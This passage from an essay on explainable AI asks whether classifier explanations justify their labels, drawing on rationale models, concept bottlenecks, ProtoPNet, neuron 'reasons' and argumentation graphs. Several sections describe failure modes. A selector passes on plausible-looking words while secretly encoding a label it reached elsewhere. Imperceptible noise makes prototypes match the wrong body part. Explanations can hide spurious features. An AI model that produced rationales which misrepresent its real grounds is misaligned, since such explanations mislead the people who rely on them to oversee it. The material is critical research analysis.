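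Jessica argues that an explanation can help real doctors, who are not ideal, by letting them compare the classifier's use of a feature with their own. For example, a highlighted patch may be one that a dermatologist had overlooked. Because explanations have so often made little difference in experiments, she recommends checking beforehand how much decisions could improve if people made full use of the patient's data. If there is hardly any room for improvement, a disappointing result doesn't show whether the explanations were useful.

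The argument about the ideal decision-maker fits the four-premise scheme. She gains nothing from the list of features because she already has every linking premise, and the list would not supply one she lacked. A doctor can get some evidence about an unfamiliar feature by having researchers retrain the classifier without it and test both versions on patients from other hospitals, much as Ribeiro and colleagues tested their classifiers on web pages. If accuracy is lower without the feature at every hospital, the feature probably carries information that the others lack, even if nobody can explain it. But the asthma pattern might well have passed this test, because other hospitals may also send asthmatic patients to intensive care. Researchers need to know why a feature goes with the disease to find out whether it would still be good evidence if treatment changed.

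## Can a classifier be built so that it decides on acceptable grounds?

Experts usually review a classifier's features after training, when the network may already depend on snow or on the word "Posting". Developers can instead design the network from the start so that its labels depend only on things a person would accept as evidence. For example, they can make it classify a text using only a short passage from it, score named properties such as "red eyes" before it scores any species, or compare parts of a photograph with parts of labelled training photographs. Attribution methods such as LIME have to reconstruct an explanation after the label is computed. In these designs the explanation is a step in the computation, so premise 1 is supposed to hold by construction.

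### Labels from a short passage

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) built a model from two networks. The first, a selector, reads a whole text and picks some of its words, which Lei and colleagues call a rationale or a justification. The second network receives only those words and makes the prediction. Nobody marks the right passages in the training texts. Instead, the two networks train together to make this sum small:

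(prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ · words selected + λ₂ · switches between selected and unselected words.

The second term favours short rationales and the third favours unbroken phrases. Six words in a row in the middle of a text involve two switches, while six scattered words involve twelve. The researcher sets λ₁ and λ₂.

Lei and colleagues tested the model on beer reviews whose writers had given star ratings for appearance, smell and palate. The model predicts each rating as a number, but the same design works for labels. For one five-star appearance rating, it should select the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". In about 1,000 reviews, people had marked which aspect each sentence was about. Of the words the model selected for appearance, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. A method that ranks words by attention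 weights did worse on all three.

These percentages depend partly on how Lei and colleagues chose the training data. Reviewers who like a beer's smell usually like its look too, so praise for the smell predicts the rating for look. The model is trained to select short passages that predict the rating, whatever they are about, so with the full collection it might have selected phrases about smell when predicting the rating for look. The researchers therefore trained it for each aspect on a subset of reviews in which the ratings were less closely linked. The selected words were good evidence about appearance in particular because of this choice of data, not because of the model's design.

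### A selector that already has the answer

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a rationale model that defeats the purpose of the design. An ordinary network first reads a whole film review and labels it positive or negative. The selector then passes on the first word of the review if the label is positive, and the first two words if it is negative. The second network only has to learn that one word means "positive" and two words mean "negative".

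Suppose the review is "The plot creaks but I adored it", and the ordinary network labels it positive. The selector passes on only "The" as the rationale, and the second network outputs "positive". If researchers add "plot" to the rationale, the label flips. The second network's output therefore depends on the rationale, but the word "The" is not evidence that the reviewer liked the film.

Any reader would notice the problem with that rationale, so Zheng and colleagues also describe a disguised version. It passes on the three most positive words if the ordinary network's label is positive, and the three most negative words if it is negative. A reader who sees "adored" will probably be satisfied, though the ordinary network might have based its label on the director's name. The reader would also miss the word "creaks", which bears on premise 4. Zheng and colleagues argue that a selector should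 gather all the relevant evidence and leave the weighing to the second network. They warn that a flexible enough selector could learn during ordinary joint training to pass on a finished label, even if nobody designed it to.

Their experiments instead measured how well people can predict what a selector will pick. They trained two rationale models to grade sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale, then replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". When the grade stayed the same, the selected words still changed in 33.5% of cases for the more accurate model and 22.6% for the other. In the more accurate model, over 70% of these changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who had studied ten examples then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, where guessing would give about 40.

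This is good evidence that people did not understand these selectors, but it doesn't show that the selectors were passing on finished labels. If a sentence contains several equally good pieces of evidence, a selector that doesn't pass on finished labels might also switch between them after a small change.

Training the two networks separately is one way to stop them from developing a code. It also avoids having to average over every possible selection of words, which *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) identifies as a practical difficulty of joint training. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes a pipeline in which a first model scores the importance of each word, an extractor learns to pick the important ones, and a new classifier learns from the extracts alone. But the first model still reads the whole text,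 so the extractor could learn to pick words that fit a label the first model reached on other grounds.

### Concepts first, then the label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a list of properties that people choose in advance, which they call concepts. The model has two stages:

label = f(g(x)).

Here x is the photograph, g gives each concept a score, and f turns the concept scores into a label. Information is supposed to reach f only through the scores.

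An invented model with three concepts and two birds shows how this works. Suppose f computes

Western Grebe = 3 · red eyes + 1 · white neck

Laysan Albatross = 3 · hooked bill + 1 · white neck

and outputs the label with the higher total. For a photograph of a grebe in poor light, g scores red eyes at 0.1, white neck at 0.9 and hooked bill at 0.4. The grebe's total is 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 and the albatross's is 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1, so the label is "Laysan Albatross". A birdwatcher looks at the photograph, sees that the eyes are red, and changes that score to 1. The grebe's total rises to 3.9 and the label becomes "Western Grebe". She has corrected the label without having to know which bird it was.

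The formula for f also contains the linking premise, because its weights make red eyes count as evidence for a grebe and a hooked bill as evidence for an albatross. An ornithologist can check this premise before the model labels any photographs. In the bird classifier that Koh and colleagues trained, f was a single layer of such weights, linking 112 concepts to 200 species.

They trained g and f in several ways. Separate training teaches f from the true concepts and g from the photographs. Joint training adjusts both at once and minimises

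error in the label + λ · error in the concepts,

so g can change what its scores measure if that helps f. An ordinary network without concepts mislabelled 17.5% of the test birds. The jointly trained concept model mislabelled 19.9% and the separately trained one 24.0%. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from ten signs such as bone spurs, the concept models were at least as accurate as the ordinary network.

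Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's help by replacing some of the model's concept scores with the true values. Correcting two of the ten signs in each knee X-ray reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with birds, but a large improvement required correcting several groups of concepts. One X-ray model, trained with λ so low that the concept scores mattered little in training, did slightly worse after correction. Koh and colleagues warn that corrections make sense only if the scores match the true concepts.

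They also tested how much the models depended on background. For training, they pasted each species onto its own kind of scene, such as a forest path or a coffee shop, and for the test they shuffled the pairings. The ordinary network then misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the concept models still misclassified 48% to 50%. The concept models depended less on background because several species share a concept such as "black wings". The training photographs therefore show the concept against several backgrounds, which makes background a worse guide to the concept than to the species.

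### When "red eyes" means more than red eyes

Suppose two species both have red eyes, so that the true value of the concept is 1 for each. If g usually gives one species 0.95 and the other 0.85, f can tell them apart by their scores for a property on which they don't differ. Researchers call this *information leakage*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage about the label as

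I(concept score; label) > I(true concept; label),

where I measures how much knowing one thing tells us about the other. Scores can also leak information about other concepts.

A classifier's concept scores can have low measured leakage, meaning they carry little extra information, and still not be the grounds for its label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, and the one with almost no leakage (0.0017, against 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model) predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

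Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.95 and 0.85, but the usual training labels for birds cause a further problem. Koh and colleagues set the labels for each species by majority vote. If most photographs of crows were marked "black wings", every photograph of a crow got that label, even when the wings were hidden. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the same labels. A network that can recognise a crow can then score "black wings" correctly without using any information from the wings. High accuracy on the concepts is therefore not evidence that the scores depend on the properties they are named after.

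Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the species-wide labels in the standard collection of bird photographs matched what an annotator had recorded for the individual photograph only about 82% of the time. They then trained classifiers on the annotators' records alone. The best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time, whereas the accuracy reported for concept models is commonly over 70%. The 37.5% figure isn't a strict upper limit, since only one person annotated each photograph and a network may pick up shades of colour that a yes-or-no record misses. But the gap is so large that the extra accuracy needs some other explanation.

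Part of the accuracy comes from information that bypasses the concept scores. A concept embedding model, a popular variant, stores a list of numbers for each concept as well as the single score that people see. It identified 76.9% of the birds, but Saralajew and colleagues could identify only 69.7% from the visible scores alone. When they trained the model on the annotators' records instead of the species-wide labels, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%.

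The rest is in the scores themselves. To find out how it gets there, they limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on, then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from those scores.

| Area behind each concept score | Accuracy on concepts | Accuracy on species |
|---|---|---|
| most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
| a patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 43% |
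| a patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32% |
| a patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 16% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores carry about as much information about the species as the annotators' records do. The restriction therefore removes most of the unexplained accuracy, but overall accuracy falls by 29 percentage points. Some of this drop may have other causes, because Saralajew and colleagues had to change the type of network as well as the patch size. Training the local model jointly with the label raised its species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered its concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

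A score computed from a small patch of a photograph can still come from the wrong part of the bird. Because the location of each local score is known, Saralajew and colleagues could compare it with the part the concept describes. After training on species-wide labels, scores for head concepts came from near the head 80% of the time, but scores for body concepts came from near the body only 18% of the time. Scores for wing and tail concepts also came mostly from the head. The head is the best guide to the species, and with these labels, knowing the species is enough to get every concept right. Training on the annotators' records gave more balanced results, 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but scores for tail and leg concepts still usually came from the wrong place.

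They then blurred the part that each concept describes. In the concept embedding model, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the species label in 19.4% of cases, which shows that the label depended on the blurred part in a way the score barely reflected.

An accurate correction can still make such a model give the wrong label. Suppose that the invented bird model scores "red eyes" by the general look of a grebe. In another photograph of a grebe, the eye is in shadow and looks black, but the "red eyes" score is 0.9 because the rest of the bird looks like a grebe. With a white neck at 0.9 and a hooked bill at 0.1, the totals are 3.6 for the grebe and 1.2 for the albatross. The birdwatcher sees no red in the eye and sets the "red eyes" score to 0. The grebe's total drops to 0.9 and the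 label changes to "Laysan Albatross". She was right about the eye, but f had learned to use the score as evidence about the whole bird.

### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful, because a list of concepts rarely contains everything that matters for the label. Developers often add a side channel, a set of extra, unnamed numbers that goes straight to f. On this view, leakage is benign if the side channel contains all the relevant information that the concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in its own score.

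*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that these conditions are not enough. Even when the second holds exactly and the first comes arbitrarily close to holding, correcting a concept can make the predictions worse by any amount.

However, f can learn to rely on the mistakes in g. Suppose g scores red eyes correctly in bright photographs but reverses the scores in dark ones, and the side channel records whether a photograph is dark. Then f can learn to reverse the score whenever the photograph is dark, and its labels will be right. If a birdwatcher corrects the score from 0 to 1 in a dark photograph, f will reverse the corrected score back to 0.

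Earlier work had trained models to do well once an expert has corrected every concept. In practice an expert will correct only a few, so Verghese and colleagues measured how models perform after only some of the corrections. They trained models on 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts and tried 512 random orders of correction. Even with the earlier training method, 91.2% of these sequences included a point where the average error was larger than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for each individual correction that increases the error reduced this share to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed close to 78% with and without the penalty. The increase in error was usually small even before the penalty was added, and the average of each model's worst increase fell by a further 92.6%.

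This makes corrections safer with almost no loss of accuracy, but it does little to support premise 2. By design, the penalty changes only f and the side channel, not the concept scores, so a "red eyes" score that depended on the whole bird would still depend on it. The side channel also weakens the case for premise 3, because if a label depends on unnamed numbers, an ornithologist cannot say whether they are good evidence for it.

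### This part looks like that part

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, avoid the need for named concepts by letting the network compare a new photograph with old ones. Their ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes for each bird species, and each prototype is the activation vector of one patch in a training photograph of that species. The network divides the new photograph into a grid of patches and measures the distance d between each patch's activation vector and each prototype. It converts the distance into a similarity score,

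similarity = log((d² + 1) ÷ (d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A d² of 1 gives a score of about 0.7 and a d² of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The network keeps the best score for each prototype and adds these up, with weights, to get a total for each species.

Chen and colleagues' ProtoPNet classifies an image by comparing parts of it with prototypes, which are parts of training images. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, it gave the head a similarity score of 6.499 to the head of a woodpecker in the training set, and the wing a score of 4.392 to a wing. It then labelled the bird correctly. Chen and colleagues present similarity to such examples as the justification for the label. Depending on the underlying network, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the same network without prototypes.

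In the four-premise scheme, F is the resemblance between two patches, and the linking premise is that birds with a part like this one are usually red-bellied woodpeckers. A person can assess this premise only if she knows in what respect the patches are alike, which she cannot learn from the score.

Bad prototypes can be easy to see. If a ProtoPNet learned to recognise wolves by snow, one of its "wolf" prototypes might be a picture of snow, and anyone could object to it. Chen and colleagues also remove some background prototypes automatically, namely those whose closest matches in the training set come from several classes. This step would not remove the snow prototype if every training photograph with snow showed a wolf.

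### Heads on stomachs

The pictures are informative only if the network and the viewer find the same patches similar. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this by adding noise to bird photographs, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. People could not see the difference, and the network still labelled the species correctly. But a prototype of a bird's head that had matched the head in the original photograph now matched the stomach even more strongly.

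Researchers tried to move the match for each of a photograph's five best prototypes, and counted a success if at least one match moved. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93.0% with another. Training the networks on noisy images reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also reduced accuracy on normal photographs, from 75.8% to 56.3% for the first network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the second.

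Hoffmann and colleagues designed this noise to fool the network, and ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain it. In a more realistic second experiment, they saved the training photographs of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. The compression is barely visible. The resulting networks correctly labelled 80% to 82% of the birds in test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% of those in the original photographs.

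Compression had become a spurious feature, like the snow behind the wolves, but the explanations showed only a head next to a similar head. When Hoffmann and colleagues switched to the uncompressed version of the same photograph, the similarity score dropped sharply, although the two heads still looked alike to a person. An ornithologist might have approved of the match because of the head's markings, but the score depended only partly on those markings.

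The remedy for this problem reduced accuracy much less. Compressing a random half of the training images, whatever the species, made the similarity scores steadier, though it did not eliminate the problem. Accuracy on the original photographs was 76% to 78%, close to that of networks trained normally. But the developers had to know about the compression before they could choose this remedy.

### Which premises the designs secure

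Restricting the design settles part of premise 1, because the last stage of the computation can use only what it receives. In a model without a side channel, that means the selected words, the concept scores or the similarity scores. But the earlier stage is still an ordinary neural network that takes in the whole text or photograph. If it selects "adored" because of the director's name, or scores the eyes by the look of the whole bird, the label depends on those things too.

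Only the concept design has an explicit general linking premise, which people can check if f is simple enough to read. The knee X-rays are a favourable case because radiologists use the same ten signs to assign the arthritis grade, so the link between signs and grade follows largely from how medicine defines the grade. The concept labels also describe the individual X-ray, whereas in the bird data they describe the species.

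For a particular knee, the developers would still have to show that the "bone spur" score depends on the spur, for instance by blurring the spur in the image and checking whether the score falls. If it does, premise 2 is well supported, and a radiologist can argue from the spur to the grade as she would without the model. If the score stays the same, the weight that f gives to bone spurs is still medically sound, but the model has applied it to a number that measures something else.

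A fixed list of concepts cannot guarantee premise 4, because it may leave out something that defeats the inference. A model with a concept for the shape of a snout would score the film crew's false snout as a real one, and it would have no concept for the glue that shows the snout is false.

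## Can neurons be read as reasons for and against a label?

In a concept bottleneck model, developers decide in advance what each inner score should stand for. In an ordinary network, nobody has assigned a meaning to the neurons, which are units that each compute one number. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, propose reading each neuron as a reason for some claims and against others. For a network that labels handwritten digits, they can report, for example, that a neuron "speaks for" the claim that the image shows a 3, with a strength of 2.36. If the neuron's activation were a good reason to believe this claim, an explanation of how the network works would contain justifications as well as causes.

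### From activations to strengths

The method applies a general theory of reasons to networks. Leitgeb, in *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons*, gives axioms for normative reasons for belief. He takes reasons to be facts that speak for a belief with a certain numerical strength, and the strength determines how far a rational person's odds should shift. Black clouds may be a strong reason to believe that it will rain, for instance, and a weather forecast may be another. The theory adds reasons together much as physicists add forces. (A simplified version is forthcoming in the journal *Erkenntnis*, according to LMU Munich.)

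To apply the theory to a classifier, Hornischer and Leitgeb choose a finite set of possible worlds, each usually an input paired with its correct label. They identify a proposition with the set of worlds in which it is true, so "the image shows a 3" is the set of all pairs labelled 3. A neuron's *reasons vector* is the list of its activations, one for each world. The vector for a group of neurons is the sum of their individual vectors.

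They then treat the vector as if it were evidence about which world is the actual one. Starting from some probability for each world, they update it by the rule

new probability of world k = e^(activation in world k) × old probability of world k ÷ total,

where the total is the sum of these products over all worlds, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The strength with which the neuron speaks for a proposition A is

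D = ½ log(new odds of A ÷ old odds of A).

Suppose there are four equally likely worlds, A is true in the first two, and the vector is (2, 1, 0, −1). The update multiplies the four probabilities by about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37 before rescaling. The odds of A rise from 1 to (e² + e) ÷ (1 + e⁻¹) = e², or about 7.39, so the probability of A rises from 50% to 88%. The log odds rise by 2, so D = ½ × 2 = 1. If D were negative, the neuron would be a reason against A. With the factor of ½, the simplest reason for A, a vector with 1 wherever A is true and −1 everywhere else, also has a strength of 1.

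The strengths D generally don't add, even though the vectors do. With the same four worlds, the vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0) each support A with a strength of about 0.72, but their sum supports it with a strength of 1, not 1.44. Updating on the sum gives the same probabilities as updating on one vector and then on the other. Hornischer and Leitgeb describe the result as a weighted average of the separate updates, which can't be right. If two worlds are equally likely and two neurons both have the vector (1, 0), each neuron alone raises the probability of the first world to 73%, so any weighted average would also be 73%, but together they raise it to 88%.

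### Handwritten digits

Hornischer and Leitgeb first tried the method on LeNet, a classic small network for reading handwritten digits, which they trained to over 99% accuracy. They used 1,024 pairs of images and labels that the network had not seen in training as worlds, all with equal probability. Strengths were low in the early layers and higher in the later ones. Each of the ten output neurons counted strongly for its own digit and against the others. This is expected, because training adjusts the network until each output neuron responds to its own digit.

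The hidden layer just before the output is more informative. It has 128 neurons, and training did not specify what any of them should respond to. The researchers intervened on 20 of them at a time, in two ways.

To turn the network away from a digit, the experimenters took images of that digit and changed the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against it. They replaced each activation a with m − 3a, where m is the neuron's average activation. This moves the neuron from its average in the direction opposite to its current activation. For every digit except 1, the label changed every time.

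They tried to make the network output a chosen digit by taking images of other digits and changing the 20 neurons that most strongly supported the chosen digit, using m − 5a. They counted a change as a success only if the network output the chosen digit. This worked about 60% of the time for all digits except 3, 4 and 9.

The 60% figure is better evidence for the method than the 100% figure. Any large disturbance might make a network drop the right label, and 20 neurons are almost a sixth of the layer. But a disturbance that scattered the labels evenly over the ten digits would produce the target label only 10% of the time. Hornischer and Leitgeb do not report a comparison with 20 randomly chosen neurons, which would show how much of the effect depends on choosing neurons by their strengths.

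Hornischer and Leitgeb also trained three copies of the network from different random starting points and found that the copies differed in which hidden neurons counted for the digit 3 and which counted against it. The marks that make a digit a 3 were the same for all three copies, so a list of neurons and their strengths describes one network's way of detecting those marks.

### Film reviews

For text, the researchers used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They treated each of the 896 numbers in each of its 24 layers as a neuron. The worlds were 1,024 prompts, each containing a different sentence. The proposition "this sentence is positive" was the set of prompts containing the 25 sentences that an automatic scoring program ranked as most positive.

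They tested the results on 500 other sentences, which the model classified with 91.2% accuracy. When the model correctly answered "positive", they changed the five neurons in the last layer that counted most strongly for that label and the five that counted most strongly against it. The answer flipped to "negative" 97.9% of the time. The corresponding change flipped 98.6% of correct "negative" answers.

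Ten neurons out of 896 is a small share, so these results are good evidence that the method finds components that matter to the answer. However, the neurons are in the last layer, just before the model produces its answer. The model may have finished assessing the sentence by then, and the ten neurons may only carry the result. A reader who knows that they matter still doesn't know whether the model relied on the word "adored" or on the name of the director.

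The researchers also asked the model what it thought of the film *Titanic* and whether it would recommend it. They raised the activations of some of the neurons that counted toward positivity or negativity and generated 100 replies under each condition. On average, the scoring program rated the replies as more positive or more negative, as intended. However, the one negative reply they print reads as more vague and garbled than critical.

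### Training a network to have better reasons

Since D is a formula, developers can include it in training. Hornischer and Leitgeb retrained LeNet with an added penalty that shrinks as each output neuron becomes a stronger reason for its own digit. They hoped that a network with good reasons would be harder to fool. To test this, they altered the images with noise designed to make the network fail.

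They also tried a different penalty, which is lower when an output neuron's vector points in nearly the same direction as the simplest reason for its digit, the one with 1 and −1.

| | Usual training | Trained for strength D | Trained to match the simplest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal images | 99.11% | 99.12% | 99.05% |
| Success in turning the network towards a digit | below 60% for six digits | 60% to 80% | well above 90%, except for the digit 2 |
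| Accuracy with moderate noise | 69.9% | 78.6% | no improvement |
| Accuracy with strong noise | 27.1% | 44.6% | no improvement |

Training for D made the network noticeably more robust without reducing its accuracy. The other penalty improved the network's reasons more, by the researchers' own tests, but did not make the network more robust. Hornischer and Leitgeb call this curious. It counts against the simple idea that better reasons produce robustness, and some other effect of the D penalty may explain the gain in robustness.

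Neither penalty can distinguish good evidence from a spurious feature that always accompanies it. In the 20 photographs that Ribeiro and colleagues picked to train their bad classifier, snow always went with wolves. On those photographs, an output neuron that responds only to snow can therefore have exactly the same activations as one that responds only to the snout. Both would then have the same vector and the same D, and training would reward them equally.

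In a third experiment, the researchers trained networks to predict from census data whether a person in Alabama earned more than a threshold, either $25,000 or $50,000. They wanted the output neuron to speak equally strongly for "above the threshold" among men and among women, so they penalised

(D among men − D among women)².

At the lower threshold, this reduced the difference in D but left two standard measures of fairness unchanged. At the higher threshold, the difference in D was already as small as it could be, and one of the standard measures improved. Here "above the threshold" means that the network predicts a high income, whatever the person earns. D therefore measures how the output neuron's activation relates to the network's own predictions, so even a perfect score would not show that any prediction is correct or that the network has good grounds for it.

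### Network, interpretation and reality

Hornischer and Leitgeb arrange their standards in a triangle of the network, the interpretation of its neurons, and reality, which is known only through data. A network is accurate if its labels match reality. Faithfulness connects the interpretation with the network, and they test it by intervening on neurons. An interpretation is *correct* if the structure it finds in the network matches the structure of reality. Correctness seems close to what a justification needs, because a faithful interpretation of a bad mechanism would not be correct.

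To test an interpretation, the researchers list the activations of all the neurons in a layer for each image. Two images are internally similar if their lists are close together, and externally similar if they have the same label. The interpretation passes if internally similar images are usually externally similar too. For 4,096 digit images, the researchers compressed each image's 128 activations in the hidden layer to two numbers, plotted the images as points, and coloured the points by digit. The points formed clusters of a single colour. Points plotted from the first layer after the input did not, at least with the simplest method of compression.

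We learn little from this result beyond what the network's accuracy already shows. One more layer of weights turns the 128 activations into scores for the ten digits, so a network that is right 99% of the time has to keep the digits apart in those activations. If the wolf classifier had only been tested on photographs in which snow and wolves always appeared together, its hidden activations could also form two clean clusters, one for each animal. We can detect a bad mechanism with this test only if the data include cases such as a husky in the snow, and in those cases we could also detect it from the classifier's labels.

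### Is a neuron that "speaks for" a label evidence for it?

The invented wolf classifier makes it possible to compare D with evidence in the ordinary sense. Let one neuron have an activation of 1 when there is snow in the photograph and 0 otherwise, and let another do the same for the snout. In the training photographs described earlier, snow appears with 90 of the 100 wolves and 10 of the 100 huskies. After updating on the snow neuron, the odds of a wolf are

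(90e + 10) ÷ (10e + 90) = 2.17,

so D = ½ log 2.17 = 0.39. In the mountain valley, snow appears equally often with both animals, and D is 0.

| Neuron | Proposition | D in the training photographs | D in the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| snow | there is snow | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| snow | the animal is a wolf | 0.39 | 0 |
| snout | the animal is a wolf | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the worlds carry labels for snow as well as for the animal, D can help to separate premise 2, that the neuron tracks a real property, from premise 3, that this property is good evidence for the label. Hornischer and Leitgeb mention that a world could include more information than the correct label, such as who wrote the digit. But the drop from 0.39 to 0 in the table came from changing the photographs. The method did not reveal where huskies live, and someone who used only the training photographs would still report that the snow neuron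 is a reason for "wolf".

D also depends on the size of the activations, which has nothing to do with evidence. The original wolf classifier multiplies the snow input by 3. Suppose the developers move that factor into the neuron, so that its activation is 3 when there is snow, and give it a weight of 1. Each photograph's score stays the same, but the snow neuron's D in the training photographs rises from 0.39 to 0.92. Measured by D, it is now a stronger reason for "wolf" than the snout neuron, whose D is 0.5, although the snout is better evidence of a wolf.

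This is a problem for applying Leitgeb's theory to neural networks. In the theory, a reason's strength is normative, since it fixes how far a person's odds should move. If a reason really has a certain strength, the formulas may well describe the right way to respond to it. But the method replaces that strength with an activation, and the axioms don't guarantee that a rational person should respond to an activation of 3 by multiplying the odds of a world by e³.

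A positive strength would not be enough for justification even if the scale were right. The blog post *Nair on adding up reasons* gives the example of a coin with a 60:40 bias towards heads. Learning about the bias raises the probability of heads but does not justify believing that the coin will land heads. On Hornischer and Leitgeb's scale, the bias is a reason for heads with a strength of ½ log 1.5, or about 0.2. Even a much stronger reason can be too weak if the claim starts out improbable. In the clinic where one mole in 50 is a melanoma, a reason of strength 1 would raise the probability of melanoma only from 2% to about 13%.

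D is best understood as a summary of how a neuron's activations went with particular labels in a set of examples, which makes it a small track record for one neuron instead of the whole classifier. If the examples are a fair sample of the cases in which people use the classifier, a high activation can be evidence for a label, though the rate in the sample may not apply to the case at hand. The record's value also depends on where the labels came from. People labelled the digits, a scoring program labelled the film reviews, and the income experiment used the network's own predictions instead.

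### A log of propositions

Hornischer and Leitgeb present their method as a first step in a programme that the philosopher David Chalmers proposed. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers argues that researchers need to identify the propositions a system represents as well as its concepts. If they know only that the concepts of killing and of human beings are both active, they can't tell an instruction to kill people from a prohibition on it. They also need to know the system's attitude to a proposition, such as whether it represents that banks often deny loans to a certain group or has denying that group loans as a goal.

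Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, a record of a system's most relevant attitudes as they change. He allows for attitudes in a thin sense that would apply even to a thermostat, so the project need not settle whether the system has a mind. An extended version, *reason logging*, would also link an attitude to the earlier attitudes that played a substantial role in forming it. For the wolf classifier, a log might read:

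Judgement: there is snow in the photograph.

Judgement: the animal is a wolf, because there is snow in the photograph.

A ranger could understand this log far more easily than a list of activations, and could check its first line against the photograph. But the "because" would still record only what led to the second judgement. Even a complete and accurate reason log would supply only premise 1, and the ranger would still have to decide whether snow is good evidence of a wolf.

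Theories of what a component represents usually appeal to *information* (what the component's activity correlates with) or *use* (what that activity does further on in the system). Chalmers illustrates how the two can work together with an experiment on a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's activations, to tell whether there was a black tile on a given square. Such correlations are easy to find, as critics of probes point out, and do not guarantee that the network represents the tile. So the researchers also altered the activations to match a white tile on that square, and the network's moves became more appropriate to a white tile.

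A reasons vector by itself contains only information about what a neuron's activation indicates. If the activation correlates with the digit 3 but the next layer doesn't use it, the neuron still counts as a reason for 3, even though it has no effect on the label. Hornischer and Leitgeb's case therefore depends on the interventions on LeNet and the language model. These establish that groups of 10 or 20 neurons affect the label, but not that each neuron's effect is proportional to its D.

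Chalmers points out that training a probe requires knowing when the proposition is true, which is easy for a board game but much harder in realistic cases. Using the reasons method likewise requires knowing in which worlds a proposition holds. According to many theories of representation, what a state represents also depends on the system's surroundings as well as its inner workings, so even establishing that a neuron represents snow might require facts from outside the network.

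### Networks as arguments

Another approach also treats neurons as considerations for and against a label, but uses the connections between neurons instead of their correlation with labels. Researchers in computational argumentation draw arguments as points in a graph and mark which arguments support or attack others. In a weighted version, each argument has a strength that depends on the strengths of its supporters and attackers. *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* (Potyka, 2020) shows that a class of neural networks can be understood as graphs of this kind, where each neuron is an argument, connections with positive weights are support, and connections with negative weights are attacks.

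To see how this works, add a collar to the wolf classifier:

score = 3 · snow + 1 · snout − 4 · collar − 2,

and convert the score to a strength between 0 and 1 by the common formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)). In the graph, snow and snout support "wolf" and the collar attacks it. For a wolf in the snow without a collar, the score is 2 and "wolf" has a strength of 0.88. If the animal has a collar, the score falls to −2 and the strength to 0.12. In a network with hidden layers, the hidden neurons are arguments as well, and chains of support and attack lead from the input to the label.

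Many people would find "the collar attacks 'wolf'" easier to discuss than a negative weight. The attack is also sensible, since pets wear collars and wild wolves seldom do. But the graph contains the same information as the formula. In both, snow supports "wolf" three times as strongly as the snout does, in the valley as well as in the training photographs. "Supports" here means "raises the score", and whether snow should raise the score is the question already raised by premise 3.

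Potyka finds that the rule a neural network uses for computing strengths gives stronger guarantees than earlier rules designed for argument graphs. He is more cautious about how much the translation helps people understand networks, and concedes that their size and density still make them hard to understand. LeNet has 128 × 10 = 1,280 connections between its last hidden layer and its output alone, and each would be an attack or a support. He sees more promise in joining a trained network to a small graph of background knowledge. In such a system, a zoologist could write the linking premise about snouts and collars herself, though the trained part would still have to recognise a snout. Pandzic and Graff, in *A Logic of Weighted Reasons for Explainable Inference in AI*, also start from explicit reasons. They attach weights to the terms that stand for reasons in a formal logic, as a foundation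 for systems that combine logic with neural networks.

Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni's SpArX ("sparse argumentative explanations") aims to address the problem of size with a smaller graph. A smaller graph may no longer match the network's structure, so *ILLC* (2025) proposes compressing the network one layer at a time to improve the match.

Compression could hide the difference between good and bad evidence, which a justification depends on. Suppose one hidden neuron responds to snow and another to the snout. In the photographs where every wolf has snow and no husky does, the two neurons always agree, so developers who merge neurons with similar activations would combine them into one argument for "wolf". The smaller graph would describe the network accurately on those photographs, but a zoologist looking at it could not tell that the argument combined good evidence, the snout, with bad evidence,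 the snow.

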